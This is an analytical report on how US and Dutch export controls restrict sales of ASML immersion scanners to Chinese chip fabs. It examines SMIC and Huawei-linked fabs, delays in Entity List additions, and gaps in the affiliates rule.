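The Entity List, the American end-use rule and Dutch licensing can each keep an NXT:1980i out of an advanced fab. They differ in what officials and sellers need to find out first.

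| | Entity List | Advanced-node end-use rule | Dutch case-by-case licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A party to the sale is on the list | The fab develops or makes chips past the American thresholds | The exporter wants to send a listed machine outside the EU |
| What it attaches to | A legal person | A building or production site | One export, with a named recipient and end user |
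| What the seller must know | Who the real buyer is | What the fab makes | Who the end user is and what the machine is for; officials then judge the answer |
| How fast it can change | BIS can add a name by publishing a rule, but has often been slow to do so | It applies as soon as a fab starts advanced production; changing the thresholds takes a new rule | Officials can decide differently on the next application; adding a type of machine takes a new regulation |
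| Foreign-made machines | Only if American jurisdiction reaches them; for the 16 marked organisations it reaches much further, but not to exports from the 33 exempt countries | Only if American jurisdiction reaches them | Yes, if exported from the Netherlands |
| Servicing | American parts and software | American parts and software, and many services by Americans | Listed parts, software and technical knowledge, but no general ban on service work |
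| Route of diversion it misses | Front buyers, especially new companies | A change of use that the fab hides from the seller | Relocation or a change of use after delivery |

Suppose a company has one fab that makes 28 nm chips and another that makes 7 nm chips. SMIC, for example, has fabs of both kinds. If BIS puts the company on the Entity List, the seller needs a licence to supply either fab; otherwise, the list covers neither. The end-use rule covers only the 7 nm fab, whether or not the company is listed. A Dutch official can approve a scanner for the 28 nm fab and refuse one for the 7 nm fab, but has to trust that the approved machine will stay where it is.

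The Entity List is the easiest of the three for a seller to follow, because checking a name takes little technical knowledge. Its weakness is that companies can change faster than the list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS lists only certain parts of a company and named subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS wrote an "affiliates rule" to cover companies at least half owned by a listed company, but the rule still leaves out partners with no formal ownership tie.

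Sales by Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition equipment, show how unrestricted buyers can replace restricted ones. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, its sales to companies that the US government had not yet restricted rose by about $2 billion. The committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales from the first group to the second, which was taking over the same work. The later buyers may also have had plans of their own, and the figures don't show how much each explanation accounts for. Either way, the list did not stop the equipment from reaching companies that the US government soon considered dangerous.

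The end-use rule should be harder to escape by founding a new company, because it applies to any fab that makes advanced chips. CXMT, a large Chinese DRAM maker, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, but the end-use rule covers any of its fabs that make memory past the thresholds. A company may still avoid the rule if its chips fall just outside those thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service, CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its chips so that they fell just outside the limits set in October 2022, which would have let it keep its access to American equipment without hiding anything.

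### What the seller is supposed to notice

An exporter breaks the end-use rule only if it knowingly supplies an advanced fab. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, as CSIS points out, so it relies on companies to check their own customers. It publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller must investigate before making a sale. In December 2024 it added eight, including an order from a distributor that makes nothing itself and an order for advanced equipment from a fab that claims to make only older chips.

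The second warning sign is of little help with an NXT:1980i. Fabs that make 28 nm chips routinely use this machine, so an order from one of them is not suspicious. The seller would have to notice something else, such as an order for more scanners than the planned output requires, or a claim on the company's website that it makes 7 nm chips. A fab could also buy the machine intending to make 28 nm chips, then change its plans two years later, when the seller can withhold only parts and servicing.

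Sites with several production lines are harder still. According to Goujon and Kleinhans, BIS meant to let companies install and service equipment at fabs that make older chips. But the seller needs a licence unless it and its customer verify that "100% of the items" stay out of advanced production. ASML could have to track how each machine and spare part is used for as long as it supports the site. Goujon and Kleinhans thought the Dutch and American governments might instead settle on ongoing checks at a handful of suspect fabs.

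People in the industry told CSIS that these checks had often failed. They said that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese companies had used shell companies and partner firms, set up for the purpose, to deceive American suppliers and keep buying their equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2025 BIS listed several firms it accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC. These accounts are better evidence of diversion than sales totals because they concern deception or a breach of the rules. They do not show that any of the equipment was an immersion scanner, which is much harder to pass on unnoticed than a pump or an etcher.

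### The case for narrow restrictions

Supporters of fab-specific restrictions point out that most chips are not advanced. Carmakers and manufacturers of industrial and household electronics mainly need older types, including 28 nm chips made with immersion scanners. A China-wide ban would stop a 28 nm fab from expanding even if its owner never intended to make AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had calibrated its controls to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". It admitted that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

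The Select Committee wants controls to slow China's production of older chips too, so it does not see sparing that production as a benefit. It regards China's growing share of the older-chip market as a threat in itself, partly because weapons also use these chips. Its disagreement with BIS is therefore partly about the purpose of the controls. Someone who wants to limit only AI chips could agree with the committee about the risk of diversion but still think its remedy too broad.

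Narrow restrictions are also easier for allies to accept. The Dutch and Japanese governments have to justify any lost sales to their own companies, and refusing sales to a fab that supplies a foreign military is easier to justify than refusing sales to one that supplies carmakers. But allies can resist even a restriction on one company. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government argued forcefully against adding CXMT to the Entity List while CXMT was buying large amounts of equipment.

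Allied support matters because unilateral controls can push business away from American suppliers. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2023 that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid American rules. BIS replied that it had refined the controls to reduce this incentive. The zero threshold for immersion machines removes much of the incentive for lithography, since redesigning a scanner with fewer American parts no longer exempts it from American rules. But the threshold also extends American authority over an ally's products, and such measures make allies less willing to cooperate.

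The third argument concerns what suppliers can see. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 rules, one commenter warned that a Chinese chipmaker might resell part or all of a production line to a company that makes military products. BIS agreed that transfers inside China were a concern, but answered that they already need authorisation, licences can carry conditions, and equipment makers typically have staff on site to help run the machines. Some licences also require the Chinese government to issue an import certificate, which gives American officials a record to check.

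A supplier that keeps selling to a fab has a reason to keep visiting, and its on-site staff would probably notice if a scanner disappeared. They are less likely to know which customer's chips the scanner is being used to make, and their employer could lose the fab's business if they reported a suspicion. So the argument that continued sales help detect diversion is stronger for relocation than for a change of use. It also doesn't count against every kind of ban, since a government could stop new sales and still allow engineers to service installed machines.

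Supporters and critics of export controls also disagree about how the controls affect the speed at which China replaces foreign equipment. Critics argue that controls give Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, and a fab that can still buy an NXT:1980i has less reason to risk buying an unproven domestic scanner. The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that China is already trying to replace all of its foreign equipment, with or without controls. In its view, narrow controls let Chinese toolmakers concentrate on the few machines that fabs cannot import, while broad controls would force them to develop everything at once. Both effects could be real, but the second may be small for lithography because China is already putting great effort into scanners.

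### What ASML sold under these rules

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. About 90 of them, or roughly 70 percent, went to China, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The ban had nearly ended sales of the newest models to China by then, so almost all of the 90 were older models that ASML could lawfully sell to fabs outside the restrictions.

One explanation for the increase is that Chinese companies were stockpiling. CSIS says the United States and its allies update their controls about once a year, while Chinese buyers react much faster to signs that a new restriction is coming. It cites a similar rush to buy high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, within weeks of a July 2024 news report that controls were likely. A rule that still lets most Chinese companies buy the machines gives them time to stockpile before governments tighten it. A sudden China-wide ban would give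 them less time, but governments would still have to negotiate it with allies, and news of the talks would probably leak.

Some equipment makers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP a more ordinary explanation for the increase. Customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, so the companies used the spare capacity to fill Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This would mean that part of the increase was late deliveries. The explanation fits less well with the near tripling of Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, since those were new orders. Both causes may have contributed.

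China's share of ASML's revenue is lower than its share of machines sold, because EUV scanners cost far more and none go to China. In 2024 China received 59 percent of the lithography machines ASML sold but provided 36 percent of the revenue. In the first quarter of 2025 China's share of revenue was 24 percent, close to what ASML's chief executive had predicted for the year. One quarter is too short to show whether China's buying had passed its peak.

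All these figures measure lawful access to the machines, and a comparison with actual chip production shows that treating them as a measure of diversion would be misleading. On the estimate given earlier, one machine could print about 4,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so 90 machines could print about 360,000. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production in late 2024 in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month. If SMIC was printing 30,000, it would have needed about eight machines, or about 23 if they ran at a third of the estimated pace. SMIC already had more than a hundred DUV machines by early 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, so it did not need the 2024 deliveries to print that many wafers.

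Most of the machines sold in 2024 were therefore printing older chips or not yet in use, unless other Chinese fabs were making 7 nm chips on a scale that outsiders had missed. But by the same calculation, a restricted company could double SMIC's 7 nm scanner capacity by obtaining between a tenth and a quarter of the machines lawfully sold to China in one year.

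## SMIC: one company with restricted and unrestricted fabs

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes ordinary 28 nm chips in some of its fabs and 7 nm chips, including AI processors for Huawei, in others. The US government has restricted the company since 2020, but more tightly at some fabs than at others. SMIC therefore shows how well a fab-specific restriction works when the same company owns a less restricted fab next door.

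### A listing with a wide exception

In September 2020 the US Commerce Department told suppliers that they would need individual licences to sell SMIC certain equipment, because of the company's supposed links to the Chinese military. SMIC denied any military ties, according to the South China Morning Post's *US tightens exports to China’s biggest chip maker SMIC*.

That December the department put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), officials would presume denial of license applications only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or finer. They would review applications for all other items case by case. Export Compliance Daily (2020) quoted a Commerce official as saying that SMIC mainly made older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach 10 nm. SMIC said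 the listing would hold back its work at 10 nm and below, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*.

The word "uniquely" made the restriction much weaker than it looked. EUV machines met the test, but fabs use most other equipment for both older and newer chips. An immersion scanner that can also print 28 nm chips, for example, is not uniquely required for finer ones. In a letter to the Commerce Department, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman McCaul (2024) recalled warning in 2020 that this wording might restrict almost nothing.

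Licensing figures suggest he was largely right. McCaul wrote that over six months BIS approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1 percent of applications. An approved licence only permits a sale, so actual shipments may have been much smaller. The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained figures from two equipment makers. One applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The other applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied 5. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Of the applications it decided, BIS approved 83 percent of the first company's and 89 percent of the second's.

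The committee thought these approvals were very likely not for advanced equipment. BIS was therefore probably following its own policy, and the weakness was in the policy, since SMIC could also use ordinary equipment to make advanced chips.

### Stricter rules for SMIC South

According to CSIS, the listing explicitly aimed to stop SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm, but SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. McGuire says SMIC South is the company's most advanced fab and has China's largest 7 nm production line.

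Late in 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters suspending suppliers' permission to sell to SMIC South. Many suppliers had already stopped selling to the fab, but the letters halted shipments of millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one American company, Entegris, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). Entegris said it had held a valid export licence and stopped shipping when it received the letter, according to the South China Morning Post's *US targets China’s top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*.

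In November 2024 McCaul complained that only SMIC South faced a presumption of denial, while the rest of the company faced "little to no restrictions". Four weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) tightened the terms for several other SMIC companies. The terms still differed between SMIC companies, and McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that some newer sites were not on the list.

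| SMIC company or site | From December 2020 | From December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Denial presumed only for items unique to 10 nm and below | Denial presumed, except for production on 200 mm wafers; Footnote 5 |
| SMIC South, SMIC Beijing, SMIC Northern (Beijing) | Same terms at first; much stricter for SMIC South by late 2023 | Denial presumed; Footnote 5 |
| Shanghai, Tianjin and Shenzhen manufacturing companies, and four other affiliates | Same terms | Denial presumed, but some applications still decided case by case; no Footnote 5 |
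| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | Not listed | Denial presumed; Footnote 5 |
| New fabs at Jingcheng (Beijing), Lingang (Shanghai) and Xiqing (Tianjin) | Not listed | Still not listed in November 2025, according to McGuire |

The exception for 200 mm wafers does not help SMIC get immersion scanners, because these print on 300 mm wafers. The unlisted fabs matter more than this exception. When in force, the affiliates rule of September 2025 would cover only the unlisted fabs in which SMIC had a large enough stake.

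These US rules, including Footnote 5, which extends to foreign-made equipment, have little direct effect on ASML because Dutch officials decide whether a particular SMIC fab may receive an NXT:1980i.

### Why one scanner can make both kinds of chip

The tightest lines in a typical 28 nm process have a pitch of about 90 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. A 7 nm process needs about 40 nm and therefore multipatterning. But if the fab uses self-aligned doubling, the scanner only has to print lines at twice the final pitch:

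2 × 40 nm = 80 nm

A single exposure can still achieve this, so printing the lines is only slightly harder for the scanner than at 28 nm. The cuts are more difficult, but an NXT:1980i can make them with somewhat lower speed and yield.

A fab can switch a scanner from 28 nm to 7 nm by loading different masks and changing the settings, without altering the machine or telling ASML. Much of the equipment used between exposures also works for both generations. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, the analyst Doug O'Laughlin gave the example of a metal deposition tool that fabs use for widely spaced lines but that can also handle narrower ones.

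This gives SMIC two ways around a restriction on SMIC South. It could buy a scanner for an unrestricted fab and then move it to SMIC South, or it could keep it at the unrestricted fab and use it to make 7 nm wafers there.

The second way would divert only part of a fab's capacity. In a hypothetical case, a site declared as 28 nm has 20 immersion scanners and uses a tenth of their time for 7 nm wafers. That time equals the full output of two scanners, or about 8,000 wafers a month on the earlier estimate. Even this small share would add substantially to SMIC's estimated 7 nm output.

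### What 7 nm chips prove

SMIC's production of 7 nm chips is the best-documented fact, because anyone can buy a phone that contains one and take it apart. McCaul called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" for a violation of American export law. He argued that if SMIC had obeyed its licences, the fab would have lacked the American tools and parts it needed.

A teardown can identify the process used to make a chip, but not which scanner printed it or who was supposed to own that scanner. SMIC South also had lawful suppliers. Entegris was shipping to it under licence until late 2023, and Dutch and Japanese companies could sell it many things that American companies could not. On the earlier estimates, SMIC as a whole had far more DUV machines than its 7 nm production needed. SMIC may still have broken the rules, but its 7 nm output is weak evidence that it did.

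### The bridge between two fabs

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024), published by SemiAnalysis, reported that a "wafer bridge" connected two SMIC fabs. An automated overhead track carries wafers between the buildings, so they form a single fab for production purposes. According to the article, the US government had listed one building, which worked on advanced chips, while the other could import equipment because it officially made only older chips. McCaul identified the restricted building as SMIC South.

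A bridge like this would let SMIC divert a scanner without moving it. SMIC could send a wafer from the restricted fab to the unrestricted one, expose it there and bring it back. An inspector who compared serial numbers with delivery records would still find every machine where it should be. The unrestricted scanners could print just the simpler immersion layers, which would free the restricted fab's own scanners for the critical ones.

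Only one published source reports that the bridge exists, though satellite images or a visit could confirm it. Its use for diversion is an inference. Patel and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the two fabs share nothing, but they give no record of a wafer crossing the bridge for a prohibited purpose. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies don't usually build an automated track and leave it idle, but some or all of the traffic could be older chips.

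Two members of Congress have repeated the claim in letters without adding evidence. McCaul cited the SemiAnalysis article a week after it appeared. Tom's Hardware reported that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee, later mentioned "a recent report" about the bridge when he criticised the December 2024 rules for still applying fab by fab.

### Moving equipment between sites

Patel and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which a supplier delivers equipment to a warehouse and the buyer later moves the equipment to any fab. They give no example involving SMIC, so this remains an allegation. The method is also less plausible for scanners, because ASML helps install and service them.

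The US government came closest to an official finding in its December 2024 rule. BIS listed SMIC's research company in Shanghai and a chip innovation centre in Beijing because they had "acquired or attempted to acquire" American tools or components that might support advanced production at listed companies' fabs. This is better evidence than a commentator's suspicion because a committee of several government departments made the decision. But BIS published no details of the purchases and described the support for advanced production only as a risk. The finding also concerns American equipment, which does not include immersion scanners.

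### Sites declared as 28 nm

McGuire discusses the three newer fabs at Jingcheng, Lingang and Xiqing in an appendix to his testimony. Their stated purpose is 28 nm development, but he writes that "evidence suggests they are actively pushing technology and production well below the 28nm threshold". He also considers SMIC's unlisted affiliates a significant diversion risk. McGuire worked on these controls in government and may know more than he can publish, but the appendix does not set out the evidence for his claim about the fabs, so outsiders can treat it only as an informed allegation. "Well below the 28nm threshold" is also vague, because the American restrictions on advanced logic chips start at 16/14 nm. A fab making ordinary flat transistors at 20 nm would fit his description without crossing that line.

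SemiAnalysis made a broader accusation, which CSIS quoted at length. It claimed that SMIC bought tools "for '28nm'", lied to the sellers, used the tools for 7 nm, and expanded 28 nm production much less than it said. It also suggested that some people at the equipment companies might know this and be ignoring it. CSIS called the claims provocative but thought the US government gave them some credence, because the government later added new warning signs that suppliers must check.

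The new warning signs show that officials were worried about false declarations, but they do not confirm this one. The accusation covers equipment such as etchers and deposition tools, but not scanners. One of the companies it names, Applied Materials, has settled with the US government over shipments to SMIC but makes no lithography machines. The same deception would work with an NXT:1980i, but nobody has publicly documented SMIC buying one for 28 nm and using it for 7 nm in breach of a rule or licence.

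An outsider could test for secret 7 nm production by comparing the number of scanners at a site with the number of wafers it finishes. A 7 nm wafer needs many more immersion exposures than a 28 nm wafer, so a fab that secretly made 7 nm chips would finish fewer wafers than its scanners could support at 28 nm. But a fab that had stockpiled scanners, or was still installing them, would also finish fewer wafers than expected. The outsider would need production records to distinguish these cases.

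### How far a wider restriction would have reached

If the US government had listed all of SMIC in December 2020, added each new subsidiary as it appeared, and refused every licence, SMIC could not have lawfully bought American equipment for a supposedly ordinary fab and then used it for advanced chips. Officials would not have needed to know what crossed the wafer bridge, because neither building could have lawfully received new American equipment.

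ASML could still have sold SMIC scanners from the Netherlands. A company-wide restriction on immersion machines would have needed a matching Dutch decision, and the Netherlands had no rule to support one in 2020. If the Netherlands had adopted such a restriction, SMIC could not have bought the immersion scanners that its sites later received. SMIC might still have started making 7 nm chips with the machines it already owned, because it needed only a small number, but the restriction would have limited how much production could grow. CSIS reports that SMIC once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month. On the earlier estimate, that would take at least 50 scanners, and perhaps 150 if they ran at a third of the estimated pace.

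A ban covering all of SMIC would also have stopped new scanners for its 28 nm production, including chips for customers with no connection to AI or the military. A China-wide ban would go further and stop new scanners for every Chinese chipmaker.

Almost all the evidence about SMIC concerns possible diversion within one company. It is therefore a good argument against restricting only individual fabs, but a weaker one for a China-wide ban, because a company-wide restriction would also cover connected buildings and false declarations by SMIC's own sites. Only a China-wide ban would stop another Chinese company from buying a new scanner and passing it to SMIC. McCaul argues that Chinese law creates this danger by allowing the government to compel a company to transfer equipment even if the transfer breaks American law.

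A China-wide ban would also limit a rival that took over SMIC's work. In April 2026 the US government sent letters blocking shipments of tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026). Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Huali, a Hua Hong subsidiary, was planning to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

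If Hua Hong bought its scanners lawfully and no condition limited their use, this would be substitution, not diversion. Listing every part of SMIC would not have prevented it. An earlier China-wide ban would have stopped Hua Hong from buying more scanners but would not have removed those already in its fabs.

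## Fabs linked to Huawei: new companies and late listings

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, also designs AI chips and is on the Entity List. US officials and legislators suspect that it has got around the list's restrictions with the help of four outwardly independent fabs. Pengxinwei (usually called PXW), Pengxinxu and SwaySure are in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, and SiEn is in Qingdao. None of the four was on the Entity List before December 2022.

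Officials already knew of SMIC, but they first had to find out that these four fabs existed and whom they worked for.

### The evidence of a link

The best-documented link is between the Shenzhen fabs themselves. Citing Chinese company records, the House Select Committee on the CCP says that PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure all belong to the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which in turn belongs to the city's state-assets commission. The group also owns SiCarrier, an equipment maker. SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary. The fabs that buy ASML's machines therefore have the same owner as a company trying to replace those machines. The committee predicts that the fabs' imported equipment will speed up SiCarrier's work.

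The evidence about Huawei's role is more mixed. In a letter of 16 October 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn. They wrote that former Huawei executives run SwaySure and that the company reportedly does research with Huawei, but the sources they cited for this are weak ones, posts on a Chinese web forum and a question-and-answer site. The Taipei Times (2024) noted that they also relied on Bloomberg's reporting. According to the letter, press reports on the fabs included site visits, which carry more weight than the online posts.

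SiEn does not appear among the Shenzhen group's companies. The committee says Huawei at least seriously discussed investing in SiEn, and cites a January 2021 Nikkei Asia article.

The US government eventually listed all four. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) listed PXW because it represented "a risk of diversion" to a company already on the list. In December 2024 it listed the other three because they posed a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's work on advanced chips. To list a company, officials from several departments need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it poses such a risk, and they do not have to show that a machine has already been transferred.

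Whether equipment sales to these fabs were lawful before BIS listed them depends partly on Huawei's role. If Huawei only bought the fabs' chips, an American company could sell the fabs ordinary equipment without a licence until they were listed. If the fabs were front buyers diverting the equipment to Huawei as the hidden end user, the sales needed a licence from the start, because the Entity List applies to every party to a transaction. The published evidence does not settle which role Huawei had.

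### From warning to listing

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, describes PXW as a company established in 2021 to buy chipmaking equipment and materials. Bloomberg reported on 5 October 2022 that PXW might help Huawei avoid American sanctions. PXW's listing took effect 72 days later, on 16 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

The other three fabs had much longer before they were listed. On 23 August 2023, Bloomberg reported an industry association's warning that Huawei was building a secret network of chip plants. The committee's letter cites this report when it names the three fabs. BIS listed them on 2 December 2024, more than 15 months after the report but only 47 days after the letter.

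The table uses the same period, 2022 to 2024, for every fab because the committee's sales data cover those years. Its last row counts the months in which no rule naming the fab required American suppliers to get a licence.

| | PXW | Pengxinxu | SwaySure | SiEn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding or earliest dated report | Founded in 2021 | Network report, August 2023 | Report on its planned memory fab, June 2022 | Report on talks with Huawei, January 2021 |
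| Public warning | 5 October 2022 | 23 August 2023 | 23 August 2023 | 23 August 2023, or January 2021 if the talks count |
| Major suppliers, 2022–2024 | ASML and Tokyo Electron | All five large toolmakers | All five large toolmakers | All five large toolmakers |
| Added to the Entity List | 16 December 2022 | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
| Months from warning to listing | 2.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3, or nearly 47 |
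| Months unlisted, 2022–2024 | 11.5 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

These counts are an upper limit on lawful American sales, because from October 2022 the end-use rule also applied to any of these fabs that made advanced chips.

For immersion scanners, the most important dates are those of the Dutch export controls. ASML could sell these fabs the newest models until the end of 2023, and it could sell them the NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence until September 2024, about a year after the network report.

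The December 2024 listing made little legal difference for scanners shipped from the Netherlands, because Dutch exports are exempt from the Footnote 5 rule on foreign-made equipment. BIS gave the three newly listed fabs a Footnote 5 mark, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) shows that PXW received the same mark. BIS presumes denial for an NXT:1980i going to any of the three, but reviews some simpler equipment for Pengxinxu and SwaySure case by case.

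### What the fabs bought

The committee ranked each toolmaker's Chinese customers for 2022 to 2024. Only eight companies, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top 30 customers of all five toolmakers. PXW made the top 30 only for ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two toolmakers based outside the United States.

This difference fits the dates of the listings. BIS listed PXW early, and PXW was not a major customer of any of the three American toolmakers. The fabs it listed late were major customers of all three. Early listing may therefore have curbed sales by American suppliers while leaving Dutch and Japanese suppliers free to sell. Four fabs are too few to prove this, and PXW may have needed less American equipment.

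A top-30 ranking does not show how many scanners a fab bought, or which models. ASML also sells dry machines and other equipment, and a company can rank in the top 30 with a small share of total sales. The ranking combines three years of sales, so PXW's purchases could have come before or after its listing.

In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. The committee believes these were attempts to support machines that the fabs already had. BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee reviewed them, but ASML could still supply most items from the Netherlands.

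The committee does not allege that any of these sales broke the law. It calls a company "restricted" if it was on any of three US government lists by early 2025, even if it was on none of them when it bought the equipment. All five toolmakers told the committee that they followed the rules or had adequate procedures for doing so.

The committee's revenue figures roughly measure how late the lists were. In 2024, the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA together earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, but only 2 percent from companies already restricted at the time of sale. About nine tenths of that 20 percent therefore came from buyers that the US government restricted after the sale. For ASML and Tokyo Electron together, the two figures were 19 and 9 percent, so a little over half of the 19 percent came from such buyers.

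### Did new buyers replace old ones?

The committee's figures allow a closer look at its suspicion that Lam Research moved sales from restricted companies to substitutes in 2024. Sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, or from 39 to 59 percent of Lam's Chinese revenue. But these totals include companies that were already restricted when they bought, whose share fell from 29 to 7 percent. Subtracting them leaves the buyers that the government restricted later:

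2023: 39 − 29 = 10 percent of Chinese revenue, or about $0.4 billion

2024: 59 − 7 = 52 percent of Chinese revenue, or about $3.3 billion

The increase was therefore nearly $3 billion. The committee gives $2 billion because it subtracts the fall in sales to companies already restricted. Tokyo Electron had a smaller shift of the same kind, with the share of its Chinese revenue from buyers that were later restricted rising from about 23 to 30 percent.

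SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn could be among the later buyers, but the committee does not say how much each bought from Lam. The later buyers probably also include CXMT, which the committee counts as restricted because the US Defense Department designated it a Chinese military company in January 2025. CSIS cites a report that CXMT's capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT. If Lam was one of them, part of Lam's increase may have come from an established company expanding its own business.

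Lam makes no scanners, so its sales are at most indirect evidence about them.

### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to restrict unlisted companies based on who owns them. Until September 2025, a legally separate subsidiary did not inherit its parent's place on the Entity List, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Under the "affiliates rule" published that month, the restrictions also apply to any company that listed companies, alone or together, own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS does not have to name the company.

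In a hypothetical chain, a listed chipmaker owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a new fab. The holding company is covered because 60 is more than 50. The fab is covered because a covered company owns half of it. The chipmaker's economic share of the fab is only 30 percent:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

but this doesn't matter, because the rule tests each link in the chain separately.

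Now suppose that the chipmaker owns 49 percent of the holding company, no other listed company has a stake, and the holding company owns all of the fab. The rule then covers neither the holding company nor the fab, even though the chipmaker's economic share of the fab is larger than in the previous example, where the rule did apply.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners, so they cannot avoid it by each taking a minority share. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a fab and another owns 20 percent, the fab is covered. The fab is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If the 20 percent owner has a Footnote 5 designation, the controls on foreign-made equipment also apply to the fab.

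The affiliates rule would be useful against ordinary subsidiaries. BIS listed the flash-memory maker YMTC in December 2022 but did not list its subsidiary XMC until December 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that in between, YMTC still obtained most American equipment through shell companies, and CSIS thinks XMC was arguably the most important channel. If YMTC owned at least half of XMC, the rule would have covered XMC from the day YMTC was listed.

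### Why the Shenzhen fabs could escape it

The ownership chain in Shenzhen has a different shape:

City state-assets commission → Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group → PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiCarrier

The affiliates rule extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its owner or to other companies with the same owner. Listing PXW would cover a subsidiary of PXW, but it would not cover SwaySure unless PXW or other listed companies owned at least half of SwaySure. SwaySure stayed off the list for two more years, and PXW's listing alone would not have shortened that period even if the rule had been in force from December 2022.

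BIS could close this gap by listing the investment group. The restrictions would then cover every company at least half owned by the group, including any new fab. This is the best available way to deal with a state owner that keeps founding companies, but it could also restrict businesses that have nothing to do with chips. Listing the city commission above the group would extend the restrictions even further.

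The owner could also keep its stake below the threshold. The committee says the Shenzhen commission may own just under 50 percent of Honor, a phone maker it bought from Huawei in 2020. The committee does not claim that the commission chose this figure to avoid the affiliates rule, which did not exist then.

The rule also does not cover a fab that Huawei directs informally but owns no stake in, even if Huawei chooses its managers, designs its products and buys all its output. The National Law Review explains that the test concerns ownership, not control, so even the right to appoint directors does not automatically bring a company under the rule. BIS could still list such a fab by name, but it would first have to find the fab and gather the evidence.

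### Suspended until January 2027

The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

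The rule did not return in November 2026 as planned. The two governments had extended their truce in September, and BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text has not changed and its requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS has not given a substantive reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links it to the truce.

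Lawyers disagree about whether one part of the rule still applies. That part requires an exporter that knows a listed company owns some of a buyer, but not how much, to find out the share or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring advises companies that this duty continues, while Squire Patton Boggs describes the suspension as covering every change the rule made. Under either reading, a new fab does not currently fall under its parent's restrictions just because the parent owns half of it.

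### Would a faster list have been enough?

If BIS had responded to the August 2023 warning as quickly as it did to the one about PXW, it would have listed the other three fabs in early November 2023, 13 months sooner than it did. In its letter, the committee blames part of the delay on long negotiations with allies, which it says gave Huawei time to stockpile equipment.

Even so, the three fabs would have been off the list for the first 22 months of the 2022–2024 window. Faster listing shortens the time between a warning and a restriction, but it does not prevent purchases made before anyone gives a warning. This matters for scanners because a fab needs so few of them and would keep them after a later listing.

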